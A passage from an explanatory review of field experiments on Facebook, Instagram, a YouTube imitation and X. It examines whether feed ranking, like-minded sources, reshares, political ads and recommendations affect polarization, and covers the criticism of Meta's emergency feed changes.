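Facebook's ranking also gave users a larger share of posts from their own political side and, like Twitter's, more from the other side. Chronological order cut the share from like-minded sources (friends, pages and groups whose estimated politics match the user's) from 53.7 to 48.1 percent, and the share from cross-cutting sources, those on the other side, from 20.7 to 18.7 percent. Posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences took their place.

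Most of these changes were large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. Out of every 1,000 posts, people who moved to the chronological feed saw about 14 fewer uncivil posts and 18 more from untrustworthy sources. They also saw fewer posts overall. Politics made up a 15 percent larger share of their feed, but they spent 21 percent less time scrolling, so if they scrolled at the same speed as before, they saw about 9 percent less political content in total.

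### Polarization, knowledge and participation

Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes on either platform. Iyer reports no significant difference in voter turnout either.

What we can learn from this null result (an estimate that can't be distinguished from zero) depends on how small an effect the researchers could have detected. Guess told Grossmann that the project's samples were at least ten times larger than the usual political science sample of one thousand to a few thousand people. Eckles reports standard errors of 0.01 standard deviations (SD) or more for the survey outcomes. He gives one full interval, for news knowledge, which was slightly lower among people with the chronological feed (−0.035 SD, 95 percent interval from −0.061 to −0.008).

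That interval implies a standard error of about 0.0135 SD. If the polarization estimates were about as precise, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.04 SD. That is about one degree on a thermometer gap with an SD of 25 degrees, as in the earlier worked example, or about as much as the long-term American trend adds in a little over a year and a half. The experiment would very probably have detected a change of two degrees, but would probably have missed a change of half a degree.

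Eckles had expected effects of 0.02 SD or less on every survey outcome and thought they would be hard for the experiments to detect. He based these predictions mostly on the drop in time spent on Facebook. He reasoned that people who used it less would pick up less news and political commentary, which should make them slightly less informed and their opinions slightly less consistent with their party. The results for polarization were mostly too imprecise to distinguish effects that small from zero.

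The drop in news knowledge seems to contradict the paper's headline finding of no significant effect on knowledge, probably because Eckles mainly used the unweighted results, which describe the people who took part. The paper's main estimates are weighted to describe all US users, which makes them less precise. A small loss of news knowledge among participants is therefore fairly well supported, but its size among Facebook users in general is less certain.

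### Why attitudes may not have changed

Stroud and Tucker said in the team's release that they do not know why political attitudes stayed the same. They offered three possible explanations: three months may be too short, the platforms had already been around for many years, and people get political information from many other places.

The results are at least consistent with the last of these. About 13.5 percent of what participants with the ranked feed saw on Facebook was political and around 6 percent was political news, and Guess pointed out that Americans still spend far more time watching television than using social media. Changing about 14 uncivil posts in every 1,000 is a weak treatment for someone who also watches cable news every evening and hears about the election from colleagues. Altering so few hostile posts would explain the null result without implying that such posts are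 harmless.

The changes may also have canceled each other out. People with the chronological Facebook feed saw fewer uncivil posts, which might have warmed them toward the other party, but also more politics and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which might have done the opposite. Guess said the net effect was difficult to predict with so many things changing at once. Experiments that change one kind of content at a time can separate these effects, and the project included two, one on reshared posts and one on like-minded sources.

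It's harder to judge whether three months was too short. Facebook opened in 2004, so many participants had used it for a decade or more, and Reason quotes Tucker as saying that the study could not show what the world would be like without 10 to 15 years of social media. Three months is still long for an experiment of this kind, and most later ones that found effects on polarization were shorter, so a lack of time can't be the whole explanation. A stronger version of the argument is that years of ranking had already shaped whom participants followed, and they kept following the same accounts when the order changed.

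Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, argue that short-term changes to a product rarely affect people's answers to surveys about stable attitudes. (This is Ravi Iyer, who worked on Facebook's effects on society for four years, not the Iyer who summarized the project's papers.) They point to an internal Facebook study with a larger sample, in which big changes to the algorithm had no effect on users' general sense of well-being or how meaningful they found their time on the platform. They recommend also asking about specific experiences, such as whether people recently saw a post that upset them. These questions are more sensitive, but they don't measure polarization, because someone can have fewer bad experiences on Facebook without thinking any better of the other party.

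Iyer and Schroeder also consider a chronological feed a poor benchmark, partly because it favors accounts that post constantly, as it did in the Twitter audit. They believe Facebook's internal researchers never treated it as a reasonable alternative. They expect that a feed with only friends' original posts, newest first, would perform very differently. Guess and colleagues chose chronological order because it is a simple rule that people understand, and because the platforms used it before they introduced ranking. While they were developing and running the study, advocates also began proposing chronological feeds as a reform. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents in 2021, later argued for them. The experiment tests that proposal directly, and the result is discouraging. Jennifer Pan, another lead author, said in the team's release that the "chronological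 feed is no silver bullet" for political polarization.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project as an outsider, also pointed to its timing. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that researchers are probably least likely to find a reduction in polarization during an election campaign. Candidates and news media spend those months telling voters what is wrong with the other side, and a slightly calmer feed has to compete with those messages.

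The experiment compared individual users, so it also could not measure how the ranking changes what politicians, journalists and friends write. Guess told Grossmann that effects on political elites were among the mechanisms the studies "really weren't testing at all".

### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

The ranked feed used for comparison changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's feed, known as break-glass measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not mention these changes in their paper. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out the omission in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter in *Science*, which had also published the experiment.

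Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of how often users saw links to news articles. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets by an independent rating of their factual reporting and tracked their weekly views. From Election Day, November 3, until early March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 percent lower than in the rest of the period. They argue that a considerable part of the difference Guess and colleagues attributed to Facebook's ordinary ranking may have come from the emergency version. They say readers could wrongly conclude that the feed normally protects users from misinformation.

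By a rough calculation, the criticism probably shrinks the finding on untrustworthy sources without reversing it. The experiment ran for about 40 days before the election and 50 days after it. Suppose the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent drop, starting on Election Day, and did not affect the chronological feed. Without the changes, the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed would have averaged about 3.0 percent instead of 2.6. The chronological feed, at 4.4 percent, would still have had 46 percent more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed, compared with the 69 percent that Guess and colleagues found. Even if the drop had applied from the experiment's first day, the figure would be about 28 percent.

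The calculation is crude because the two teams measured different things. Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts with repeated misinformation strikes, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to poorly rated news sites. Bagchi and colleagues also note that false claims about the election may have surged in those weeks, in which case the effect of the emergency changes was larger than 24 percent. The public does not know when most of the 63 changes started or what each one did.

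Guess and colleagues had warned in their paper that the results might differ if another ranking system replaced Facebook's usual one, but they had not addressed a change to the usual system halfway through the experiment. A year before the letter, however, Guess had told Grossmann that Facebook had added many safeguards between 2016 and 2020, and that the results gave no reason to revise what researchers believed about 2016. On this view, the results apply only to Facebook during the study period.

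*Science* published an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), alongside the letter criticizing the paper. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editorial said that Meta's emergency efforts may have swayed the paper's conclusions, and the editors wanted to make that caveat more prominent than a letter alone would have.

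The dispute mainly concerns what people saw, and it affects the attitude results less directly. The two groups were randomly assigned and lived through the same weeks with different feeds, so the null result is a fair estimate of the effect of replacing Facebook's late-2020 feed with a chronological one. The emergency changes make it harder to generalize that result to Facebook's ordinary feed. If they made the ranked feed less divisive, the two feeds were more alike than in a normal year, and an effect on polarization would have been harder to find. For the same reason, the usual gap in uncivil posts could be larger than the one the researchers measured. Bagchi and colleagues say that other results might also fail to replicate if they are connected with exposure to untrustworthy sources, but they did not test this for attitudes.

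Two parts of the study mostly avoid this problem. The third survey ended on October 23, before the emergency changes began, though by then people had had their new feed for at most a month. The 63 changes were to Facebook's feed, and the researchers found no significant change in attitudes among Instagram users either.

Bagchi and colleagues also conclude, more hopefully, that a company can set its ranking to show people less misinformation, and that Facebook did so. They cite employees who say that Facebook dropped the emergency measures for the sake of growth. They worry that a company could quietly improve its algorithm whenever it knows researchers are watching, since platforms, unlike researchers, do not register their plans in advance. They present no evidence that Meta did this in 2020, and the election itself was reason enough for the changes.

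### How independent the researchers were

The project appointed Wagner as its rapporteur, with access to meetings, documents and staff. Neither Meta nor the academic team employed him. He attended about 350 online meetings, spent more than 500 hours observing and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded that the studies were rigorous, carefully checked and ethical, and that the results can be trusted, but that the project should not be a model for future work between companies and academics because its independence was "independence by permission from Meta".

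Some of his reasons concern money and data. Meta paid for everything, so the research could not have happened without the company. The academics never had the raw data on their own computers, though they usually do in their work. Being paid by Meta would have given them access to it, but they had refused payment to protect their independence.

Wagner also questioned how much Meta's researchers volunteered. Former employees told him that they would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to mention anything nobody had asked about. After *Science* accepted one of the papers, an academic regretted that the team had lacked data on who was connected to whom. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used such data. The academic remembered being told they could not, and the Meta researcher explained that another of the project's papers was using a different kind of network data.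 Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers told Wagner that the experiments with altered feeds were the least likely to find large effects and recommended finishing those first. That order had innocent reasons, since experiments are quicker to analyze and leading journals favor them. But as a result, the public first heard about the project through headlines suggesting that Facebook was not the problem.

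Meta's own publicity encouraged that reading. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023) that the experiments added to a body of research with little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarization. *Science* objected that the company was overstating the findings. Wagner agreed, telling Hendrix that hardly any serious critic says social media alone polarizes people, so showing that it does not is no surprise. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Meta asked *Science* to add a question mark to "Wired to Split", the headline of its package about the research, and the journal refused.

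None of this is a reason to think Meta altered the results. The academics controlled the text, the plans were on file before the feeds changed, and Meta's executives were not supposed to see the findings until a few weeks before publication. Meta had more influence over which questions the academics could ask. At the start, some of them wanted to design new ways of ordering the feed and test whether these reduced polarization or helped people believe true things, but Meta refused. The academics could remove the ranking, or remove and demote some of what it showed, but they could not test a ranking with a different objective.

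## Experiments that changed which posts and sources reached users

Three more experiments in Meta's 2020 project kept the ranked feed but each changed one part of it. Some users saw fewer posts from their own political side, others saw no reshared posts, and others saw no political ads. Outside the project, an economist added news outlets to people's Facebook feeds in 2018, and another team later skewed the recommendations on an imitation of YouTube.

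Much of this work is relevant to the filter bubble, a term from the title of Eli Pariser's 2011 book. The idea is that a personalized feed keeps showing people what they already agree with, and that they grow more extreme because they rarely hear anything else. An echo chamber has the same result, but it comes from people's own choice of friends and pages.

### How much of the feed came from the user's own side

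Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how common like-minded sources were. They used a Facebook model that predicts each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and scored pages and groups by their audiences. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and those in between as neither like-minded nor cross-cutting.

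In the summer of 2020, the median American adult on Facebook got 50.4 percent of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from sources on the other side politically. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, and a slightly larger share got less than a quarter. Most people were therefore not in a bubble of like-minded sources, but one in five of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States is more than 40 million people.

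These figures are based on who posted, regardless of what the post says, so a conservative friend's puppy photo counts as like-minded content for a conservative user.

### Cutting like-minded posts by a third

Nyhan and colleagues downranked everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups as strongly as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty. The change ran for the same three months as the chronological feed, and the analysis covers 23,377 people who answered at least one post-election survey. The table shows what an average participant saw.

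| | Usual feed | Like-minded posts downranked |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Posts seen per day | 267 | 255 |

More of the freed space went to politically mixed sources (10.3 percentage points) than to sources on the other political side (7.2 points). People follow few accounts from the other side, so a feed that draws mainly on followed accounts has little opposing content to show instead. Users saw about a quarter fewer posts from sources that had repeatedly shared misinformation.

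The time participants spent on Facebook did not change significantly. Their total clicks, likes and comments on like-minded posts fell because they saw far fewer of them, but they were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw and less likely to engage with each cross-cutting one. Nyhan and colleagues take this as a sign that an algorithm cannot fully counteract people's inclination to seek out agreeable content.

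Ranking alone could explain at least some of the change in engagement rates. When Facebook downranks every like-minded post, the ones users still see are those with the highest predicted engagement. The posts that replace the rest previously ranked too low to be seen. The engagement rate would then rise for like-minded posts and fall for the others even if nobody's tastes or habits had changed.

None of the eight main attitude measures changed significantly. They were affective polarization, ideological extremity, three measures of ideological consistency (in issue positions, in views of social groups, and in votes and candidate ratings), and three measures of beliefs about the election and its rules. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, for votes and candidate ratings, was a nonsignificant 0.056 SD toward more consistency, whereas opponents of echo chambers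 would hope for less.

The researchers call these results precise and say the experiment rules out effects of 0.12 SD or more. That limit is not very tight. If the thermometer gap has an SD of 25 degrees, as in the earlier worked example, 0.12 SD is three degrees, or five years of the American trend. However, the limit covers all eight measures, including the least precise one, and the estimate for affective polarization was less than one degree. For participants, rather than Facebook users in general, the researchers put the minimum detectable effect on affective polarization at 0.019 SD, or about half a degree. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect on Facebook users and against a modest one on participants.

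The researchers also looked for groups that might have reacted differently, such as people with extreme views, little political knowledge or very one-sided feeds. None of the 272 estimates for these groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. The effects also did not vary by how long someone had been on Facebook. If years of like-minded posts had already hardened the views of long-time users, newer users might have reacted more, though this comparison can miss small differences.

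*Author Correction* (2023) removed one inaccurate row, about enforcement of a Facebook content policy, from a supplementary table. The correction does not affect the results above.

### Few of the missing posts were political

At the median, only 6.9 percent of what American adults saw on Facebook was political and 6.7 percent was news, which limited what the experiment could change. At that rate, someone who sees 267 posts a day sees about 18 political posts. About 10 of these come from like-minded sources, based on the median user's 55 percent share. The experiment cut like-minded posts by 36 percent, so if political posts fell in proportion, it removed about four of them a day. Participants were heavier users than most, and the team reported a 13.5 percent political share for the usual feed in the chronological experiment. Using that share, the estimate rises to about seven a day.

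The average participant lost 51 like-minded posts a day, most of them not about politics. The researchers deliberately downranked like-minded posts on every topic, because a friend's posts about church or hunting can remind people which side they belong to without mentioning a politician, and because an experiment restricted to news and politics would barely have changed some people's feeds. The experiment is therefore a strong test of whether being surrounded by one's own side matters, but a weaker test of whether partisan arguments do.

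The share of news on Facebook has also changed since 2020. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracks more than 5 million posts by 40 news organizations. Reactions to them fell by 78 percent between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to 21 non-news pages rose, which suggests that Meta was ranking news lower rather than losing users. Low-quality outlets lost the most. Reactions to news began to recover after Meta ended the policy in 2025. The same experiment in 2023 would probably have removed even fewer political posts.

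### Feeds without reshares

Reshared posts, which a friend, page or group passes on from someone else, made up more than a quarter of what Facebook users saw in 2020. Posts go viral through resharing, and critics have proposed removing reshares from feeds to limit the harm viral posts do. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this by removing all reshared posts from some participants' feeds for three months. They expected that seeing less inflammatory content would make people less polarized, and that people would also become less informed about the campaign.

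According to Iyer, the share of posts from friends in users' feeds fell by 10 percentage points, and posts from groups took most of their place. The share from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 51.1 percent and the share from sources on the other political side fell from 20.7 to 19.7 percent, while the share from politically moderate sources rose. People clicked and reacted less, but they spent only about 5 percent less time on Facebook, compared with 21 percent less with the chronological feed, and they did not move to other apps in significant numbers.

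Political news fell substantially, including news from untrustworthy sources. Iyer gives a drop from 6.2 to 2.5 percent of the feed for untrustworthy sources alone, but these figures probably describe all political news. If untrustworthy sources made up only 2.6 percent of the usual feed, as the team reported for the chronological experiment, their share could not have started at 6.2 percent, which is much closer to the share of political news in the usual feed.

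Removing reshares did not significantly change affective or issue polarization, trust in the media, belief in the legitimacy of the election or support for political violence. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* does report a clear drop in participants' news knowledge, specifically their ability to recognize recent events, although it is less certain that the drop would apply to all Facebook users. The removed reshares had included some ordinary reporting.

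A ban on reshares therefore seems a poor way to reduce polarization. It would remove true stories along with false ones, and users who saw no reshares in this experiment knew measurably less about the news. There may still be other reasons for a ban, since an experiment on individual users can't show how publishers and politicians would write if their posts couldn't be reshared.

### Feeds without political ads

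Much of the debate about ranking doesn't apply to political ads, because campaigns pay for them and choose whom to target. Political ads were also a major concern in 2020, after the scandals over Russian ads and Cambridge Analytica in the 2016 presidential election. Allcott and colleagues removed political ads for six weeks before the 2020 election from random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

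The team detected no effect on polarization, political knowledge, the perceived legitimacy of the election, candidates' favorability or turnout, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately. If the team split the Facebook participants into equal halves, the simple formula from earlier gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.03 SD, which is less than one degree on the thermometer. Weighting the sample to match Facebook's users would raise that figure.

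Most presidential ads were aimed at the party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money. That helps explain why the ads had no detectable effect on opinions of the candidates, since they mostly reached people who had already chosen one. But it makes it more surprising that the ads had no detectable effect on campaign contributions either. Perhaps regular donors had plenty of other reminders, such as email and text messages. These results are weak evidence about whether ads can persuade undecided voters, because most of the ads in the study were not aimed at them.

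### Adding news from the other side

The experiments described so far removed something from the feed, while Levy's *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021) tested adding news outlets to it. In February and March 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users through ads. At the end of a survey, a random third saw an offer to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, usually HuffPost, MSNBC, the *New York Times* and *Slate*. Another third saw the same offer for conservative outlets, usually Fox News, *National Review*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Times*, and the rest saw no offer.

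People subscribed by clicking the ordinary "Like Page" button, without payment, and could unsubscribe at any time. Facebook then ranked the new outlets' posts along with everything else in their feeds. Among people offered outlets from their own side, 59 percent subscribed to at least one. Among those offered the other side's outlets, 48 percent did, so many people were willing to follow news they might disagree with.

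Participants also read the outlets they had subscribed to. A subset of 1,835 installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds and the news sites they visited. Over the next two weeks, those offered opposing outlets visited those outlets' websites 79 percent more than people with no offer, although the starting point was low, at 1.7 visits. The increase lasted for weeks, declining gradually.

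About two months after the offer, 17,635 participants took another survey. Those offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 SD lower on an index of affective polarization than those offered like-minded ones, and the difference was 0.06 SD among people who subscribed. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between ratings of the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller among everyone who got the offer and 0.96 degrees smaller among subscribers. Each of these thermometer differences equals roughly one to one and a half years of the American trend.

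Opinions about issues and politicians, by contrast, hardly changed (0.005 SD), even though the offers had made people's feeds much more liberal or conservative. The effect on attitudes was largest for a question about how hard people find it to see things from the other party's point of view. Levy suggests that participants learned why the other side believes what it does without being convinced by it. That would explain how affective polarization can fall while issue polarization stays the same.

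The evidence for the one-degree drop is weaker than for the change in reading habits:

- The thermometer result is significant only at the 10 percent level. The full index, which combines five questions, is more reliable.
- Fewer than half of the participants took the final survey, and people who had received no offer were more likely to take it (49 percent against 46 percent). Levy therefore compares the two offers with each other, since people in those groups dropped out at the same rate.
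- That comparison can't establish whether opposing outlets softened people or like-minded ones hardened them. Levy's estimates point to the opposing outlets, but when Levy allowed for the worst that the uneven dropout could have done, the possible range included zero.

Exposure to opposing views does not always reduce polarization. In another 2018 experiment, Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow bots that retweeted opposing views, and some participants became more polarized. Levy points out that those participants had a financial reason to keep reading and heard from opinion leaders instead of news outlets. In Levy's Facebook experiment, people who found Fox News or MSNBC infuriating could decline the offer or scroll past. A platform that only suggests opposing outlets would be closer to Levy's design.

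Levy's effect is also compatible with the null result of Nyhan and colleagues. Their experiment gave people about 16 more posts a day from the other side, but these included everything that politically opposed friends and groups posted, and few were news. An effect of 0.03 SD would fall well within their margin of error for Facebook users in general.

### Why subscribers saw less of the opposing outlets

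The browser extension also recorded how Facebook treated the new subscriptions. In two weeks, people offered like-minded outlets saw 64 additional posts from them, while people offered opposing outlets saw only 31. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since fewer people accepted opposing outlets in the first place. To separate the causes, Levy treated the number of posts a person sees from an outlet as a product:

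posts seen = subscribed × outlet's share of the feed, if subscribed × total posts seen

The middle term captures the ranking. Levy estimated how many more opposing posts people would have seen if each term in turn had been as high as it was for like-minded outlets. The ranking was the largest factor, accounting for about 40 percent of the gap. The rest came from fewer subscriptions, somewhat less time on Facebook among people offered opposing outlets, and combinations of these.

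Levy's experiment is one of the clearest demonstrations of a filter bubble because it randomly assigned which outlets people were offered. In ordinary data, people who follow outlets from both sides may be unusual in other ways. Levy does not claim that Facebook's software took politics into account. A formula that predicts clicks from past behavior will favor outlets like those a user has clicked on before, which tend to be on the user's own side. Levy also found that the gap between how often users were shown posts from their own side's outlets and from the other side's grew slightly over time, as one would expect if the ranking was learning from how people responded to the new posts.

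The evidence for the drop in Facebook use is weak, but it suggests a commercial motive for showing people less opposing news. If such news makes people log off sooner, a system built to maximize engagement will learn to show less of it.

Among people who received no offers, however, the feed was no more one-sided than the list of outlets they had chosen to follow. Levy argues that people who follow an opposing outlet on their own usually have a particular interest in it, so they click on its posts and the ranking keeps showing them more. For most users, then, changing the ranking would make little difference unless they also followed different outlets.

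### Tilted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

YouTube recommends videos from well beyond the channels a person follows, and Zeynep Tufekci argued in a 2018 *New York Times* essay that these recommendations kept leading people to more extreme videos. This pattern is called a rabbit hole, and it differs from a filter bubble because the content gets more extreme with each step. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested both ideas in four experiments with 8,883 people in total, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025).

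In three of the experiments, participants watched real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a site that looked like YouTube. After the first video, they chose each next one from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. A random half saw balanced recommendations, with two videos on each side of the issue. The other half saw slanted ones, with three videos on the same side as the one just watched and one on the opposite side.

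Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. If people had clicked at random, the difference would have been about 12 points in each case. Slanted recommendations also led moderates who started with a liberal video to watch for 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment, and those who started with a conservative video to watch for 4.9 minutes less in another. The average session was 23 minutes.

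People's views on guns and wages, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly did not change. The experiments had a good chance of detecting shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The two exceptions came from a minimum wage study with participants from the survey company YouGov. Slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who began with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05. These results may not be due to chance, since the study was the largest of the three, but the same test on a different group of people showed no effect. Neither trust in the media nor affective polarization changed consistently.

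The first video people saw mattered more than the recommendations. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who began with a conservative video ended up with more conservative opinions than those who began with a liberal one. The experiments could therefore detect persuasion, which makes the null results for the recommendations more believable.

To test whether YouTube leads viewers to increasingly extreme videos, the researchers first analyzed transcripts of the videos it recommended. Recommendations did not become more extreme, and after an extreme video they were slightly more moderate on average. The researchers then assigned 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at one level. The sequences that grew more extreme had no additional effect on opinions compared with those that stayed at one level.

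Twenty-three minutes of viewing is long for an experiment on persuasion, though far short of years of daily viewing. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable studies in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. The recommendations didn't draw on each participant's own viewing history. Participants were also only somewhat better than chance at guessing a video's politics from its thumbnail, so some may not have noticed that they were choosing a side. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube's system may have been worse before the company changed it in 2019, and that a small group of vulnerable people could be radicalized without the effect showing up in samples of this size.

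### How far the filter bubble explains polarization

Engagement ranking narrows what people see, but most of the narrowing comes from the friends, pages and groups they have chosen. Earlier recommendations from Facebook may have influenced some of those choices. The chronological feed still got nearly half of its posts from like-minded sources, only 5.6 percentage points less than the ranked feed.

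Levy's data allow a rough estimate of how much a narrow feed contributes to hostility. If Facebook had shown people the same mix of like-minded and opposing news that they read elsewhere online, the thermometer gap would have been 0.24 to 0.62 degrees smaller, or at most about one year of the trend. With equal amounts of news from both sides, it would have been 3.9 degrees smaller, but hardly anyone reads such a balanced mix, on Facebook or off it, and the calculation assumes that people would keep using Facebook as before. Both estimates are also subject to the uncertainty in the survey results behind them.

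Nyhan and colleagues suggest that adding like-minded posts might do harm even though removing them does little good. They reduced such posts because increasing them during an election would have been unethical. Liu and colleagues did increase the slant and found little effect, which counts against this idea, but they tested only two issues in a single sitting. Nobody has randomly assigned people to a more one-sided feed for months.

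If feeds polarize people, a shortage of opposing views is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. A feed with perfectly balanced sources could still consist largely of people insulting each other, and these experiments barely changed how much hostile content people saw. Downranking like-minded sources removed only about one uncivil post a day from the average participant's feed, and the researchers did not try to remove attacks on the other party.

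## The 2023 experiment on X's algorithm

Most of the Meta experiments removed something from the feeds of people who had used a ranked feed for years. In the summer of 2023, four academics at European universities ran an experiment on X that switched the algorithm off for some users and on for others who had been reading a chronological feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven weeks of the algorithm moved the chronological-feed users' opinions to the right on several political questions. Switching the algorithm off did not measurably change users' opinions, and neither switch affected how people felt about the two parties.

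### Two experiments in one

X offered its ranked feed in a default tab called "For You" and a chronological feed in a tab called "Following". Anyone could change tabs, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation. They paid people to stay on one tab.

The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. After a first survey in July 2023, it randomly assigned each person a tab and promised $2.50 for using that tab and completing a second survey about seven weeks later. Both surveys were completed by 4,965 people. Their average age was about 50, and 46 percent were Democrats, 21 percent Republicans and most of the rest independents.

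Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic tab and 24 percent the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups. The table shows some of their answers in the second survey.

| | Chronological throughout | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Prioritized issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
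| Found the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

The issues Republicans stress included inflation, immigration and crime. The investigations were the criminal cases against Donald Trump, and Volodymyr Zelensky is Ukraine's president.

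Randomization makes it fair to compare the first group with the second, and the third with the fourth. Comparing the second with the third is less reliable, because those two groups had chosen different tabs before the experiment. Still, after seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm for the experiment answered much like people who had used it all along. Only the group that kept the chronological feed throughout answered noticeably differently.

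### Effects of switching the algorithm on and off

The researchers also combined related questions into indexes. The next table gives the effects in standard deviations, where a positive number means more engagement or more conservative opinions.

| Outcome | Switched on | 95 percent interval | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 | +0.04 |
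| Objections to the Trump investigations | +0.08 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.03 | 0.00 |

(The interval in the last row is a calculation from the published p-value.)

A study that tests many outcomes will find some significant effects by chance. Combining the policy and news questions into one index reduces this risk because the index needs only one test, and it has the strongest result of the opinion measures (P = 0.004).

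Switching the algorithm on had modest effects, changing the answers of roughly five to seven people in a hundred. Judith Möller, a communication researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, called the effects small but statistically significant. She said media typically affect which issues people consider important more than they affect stable attitudes.

None of the effects of switching the algorithm off was significant at the 5 percent level. The drop in engagement came closest, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.01. A lack of participants doesn't explain this, since the switching-off experiment was three times as large as the switching-on one. For the combined opinion index, the published p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. Fully reversing the rightward shift would have produced an estimate of around −0.12, far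 outside that range.

### A shift in opinion without more hostility

Participants' priorities and views of current events changed, but their party identification and ratings of the two parties did not. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) describes a shift in a "pro-Republican direction", which is accurate for opinions on the issues but could suggest that participants moved toward the party itself.

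The null result on affective polarization is fairly precise. If the index behaved like a thermometer gap with an SD of 25 degrees, the interval for the effect of switching the algorithm on would exclude changes larger than about one degree, roughly the precision of Meta's chronological feed experiment. However, the index combines party identification with feelings about the parties. Party identification rarely changes within seven weeks, so including it may have hidden a small change in feelings.

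The results are less reassuring about issue polarization, which was not a main outcome of the experiment. The shift in opinion came almost entirely from Republicans and independents. If Democrats did not move at all, the average shift of 0.12 SD implies a shift of about 0.2 SD among everyone else, which would have taken them further from Democrats. The researchers warn that their sample is too small to compare the parties reliably, so this widening is only plausible.

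### What the algorithm promoted

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two tabs, giving the researchers more than 260,000 posts. They used Llama 3, a language model, to label each post's politics and the type of account behind it, and checked its labels against human labels.

| Type of post | Chronological tab | Algorithmic tab |
|---|---|---|
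| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm favored popular posts: the median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic tab and 40 in the chronological one. It also favored conservative posts, as Twitter's ranking had favored right-wing parties in most countries before Elon Musk bought the company. But the sample had twice as many Democrats as Republicans, and both tabs contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The algorithm therefore made a mostly liberal feed slightly less liberal.

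The largest change in the feed's political content was that the algorithm showed less than half as many posts from news outlets as the chronological feed did. It cut liberal and conservative outlets by about the same proportion. Möller considers this particularly problematic because people with the algorithmic feed saw less material that journalists had checked.

These figures do not support the idea that people moved right simply because they saw more conservative posts. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 percent for Democrats, whose opinions hardly changed, but only from 52.4 to 54.2 percent for Republicans and independents, whose opinions did change. The algorithm also showed each side more activists who agreed with it. Republicans and independents may therefore have moved because they saw more conservative activists, whom they were already inclined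 to believe. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, gave a similar explanation in T-invariant's interview *Social Networks*: "You can mostly persuade those who are in doubt."

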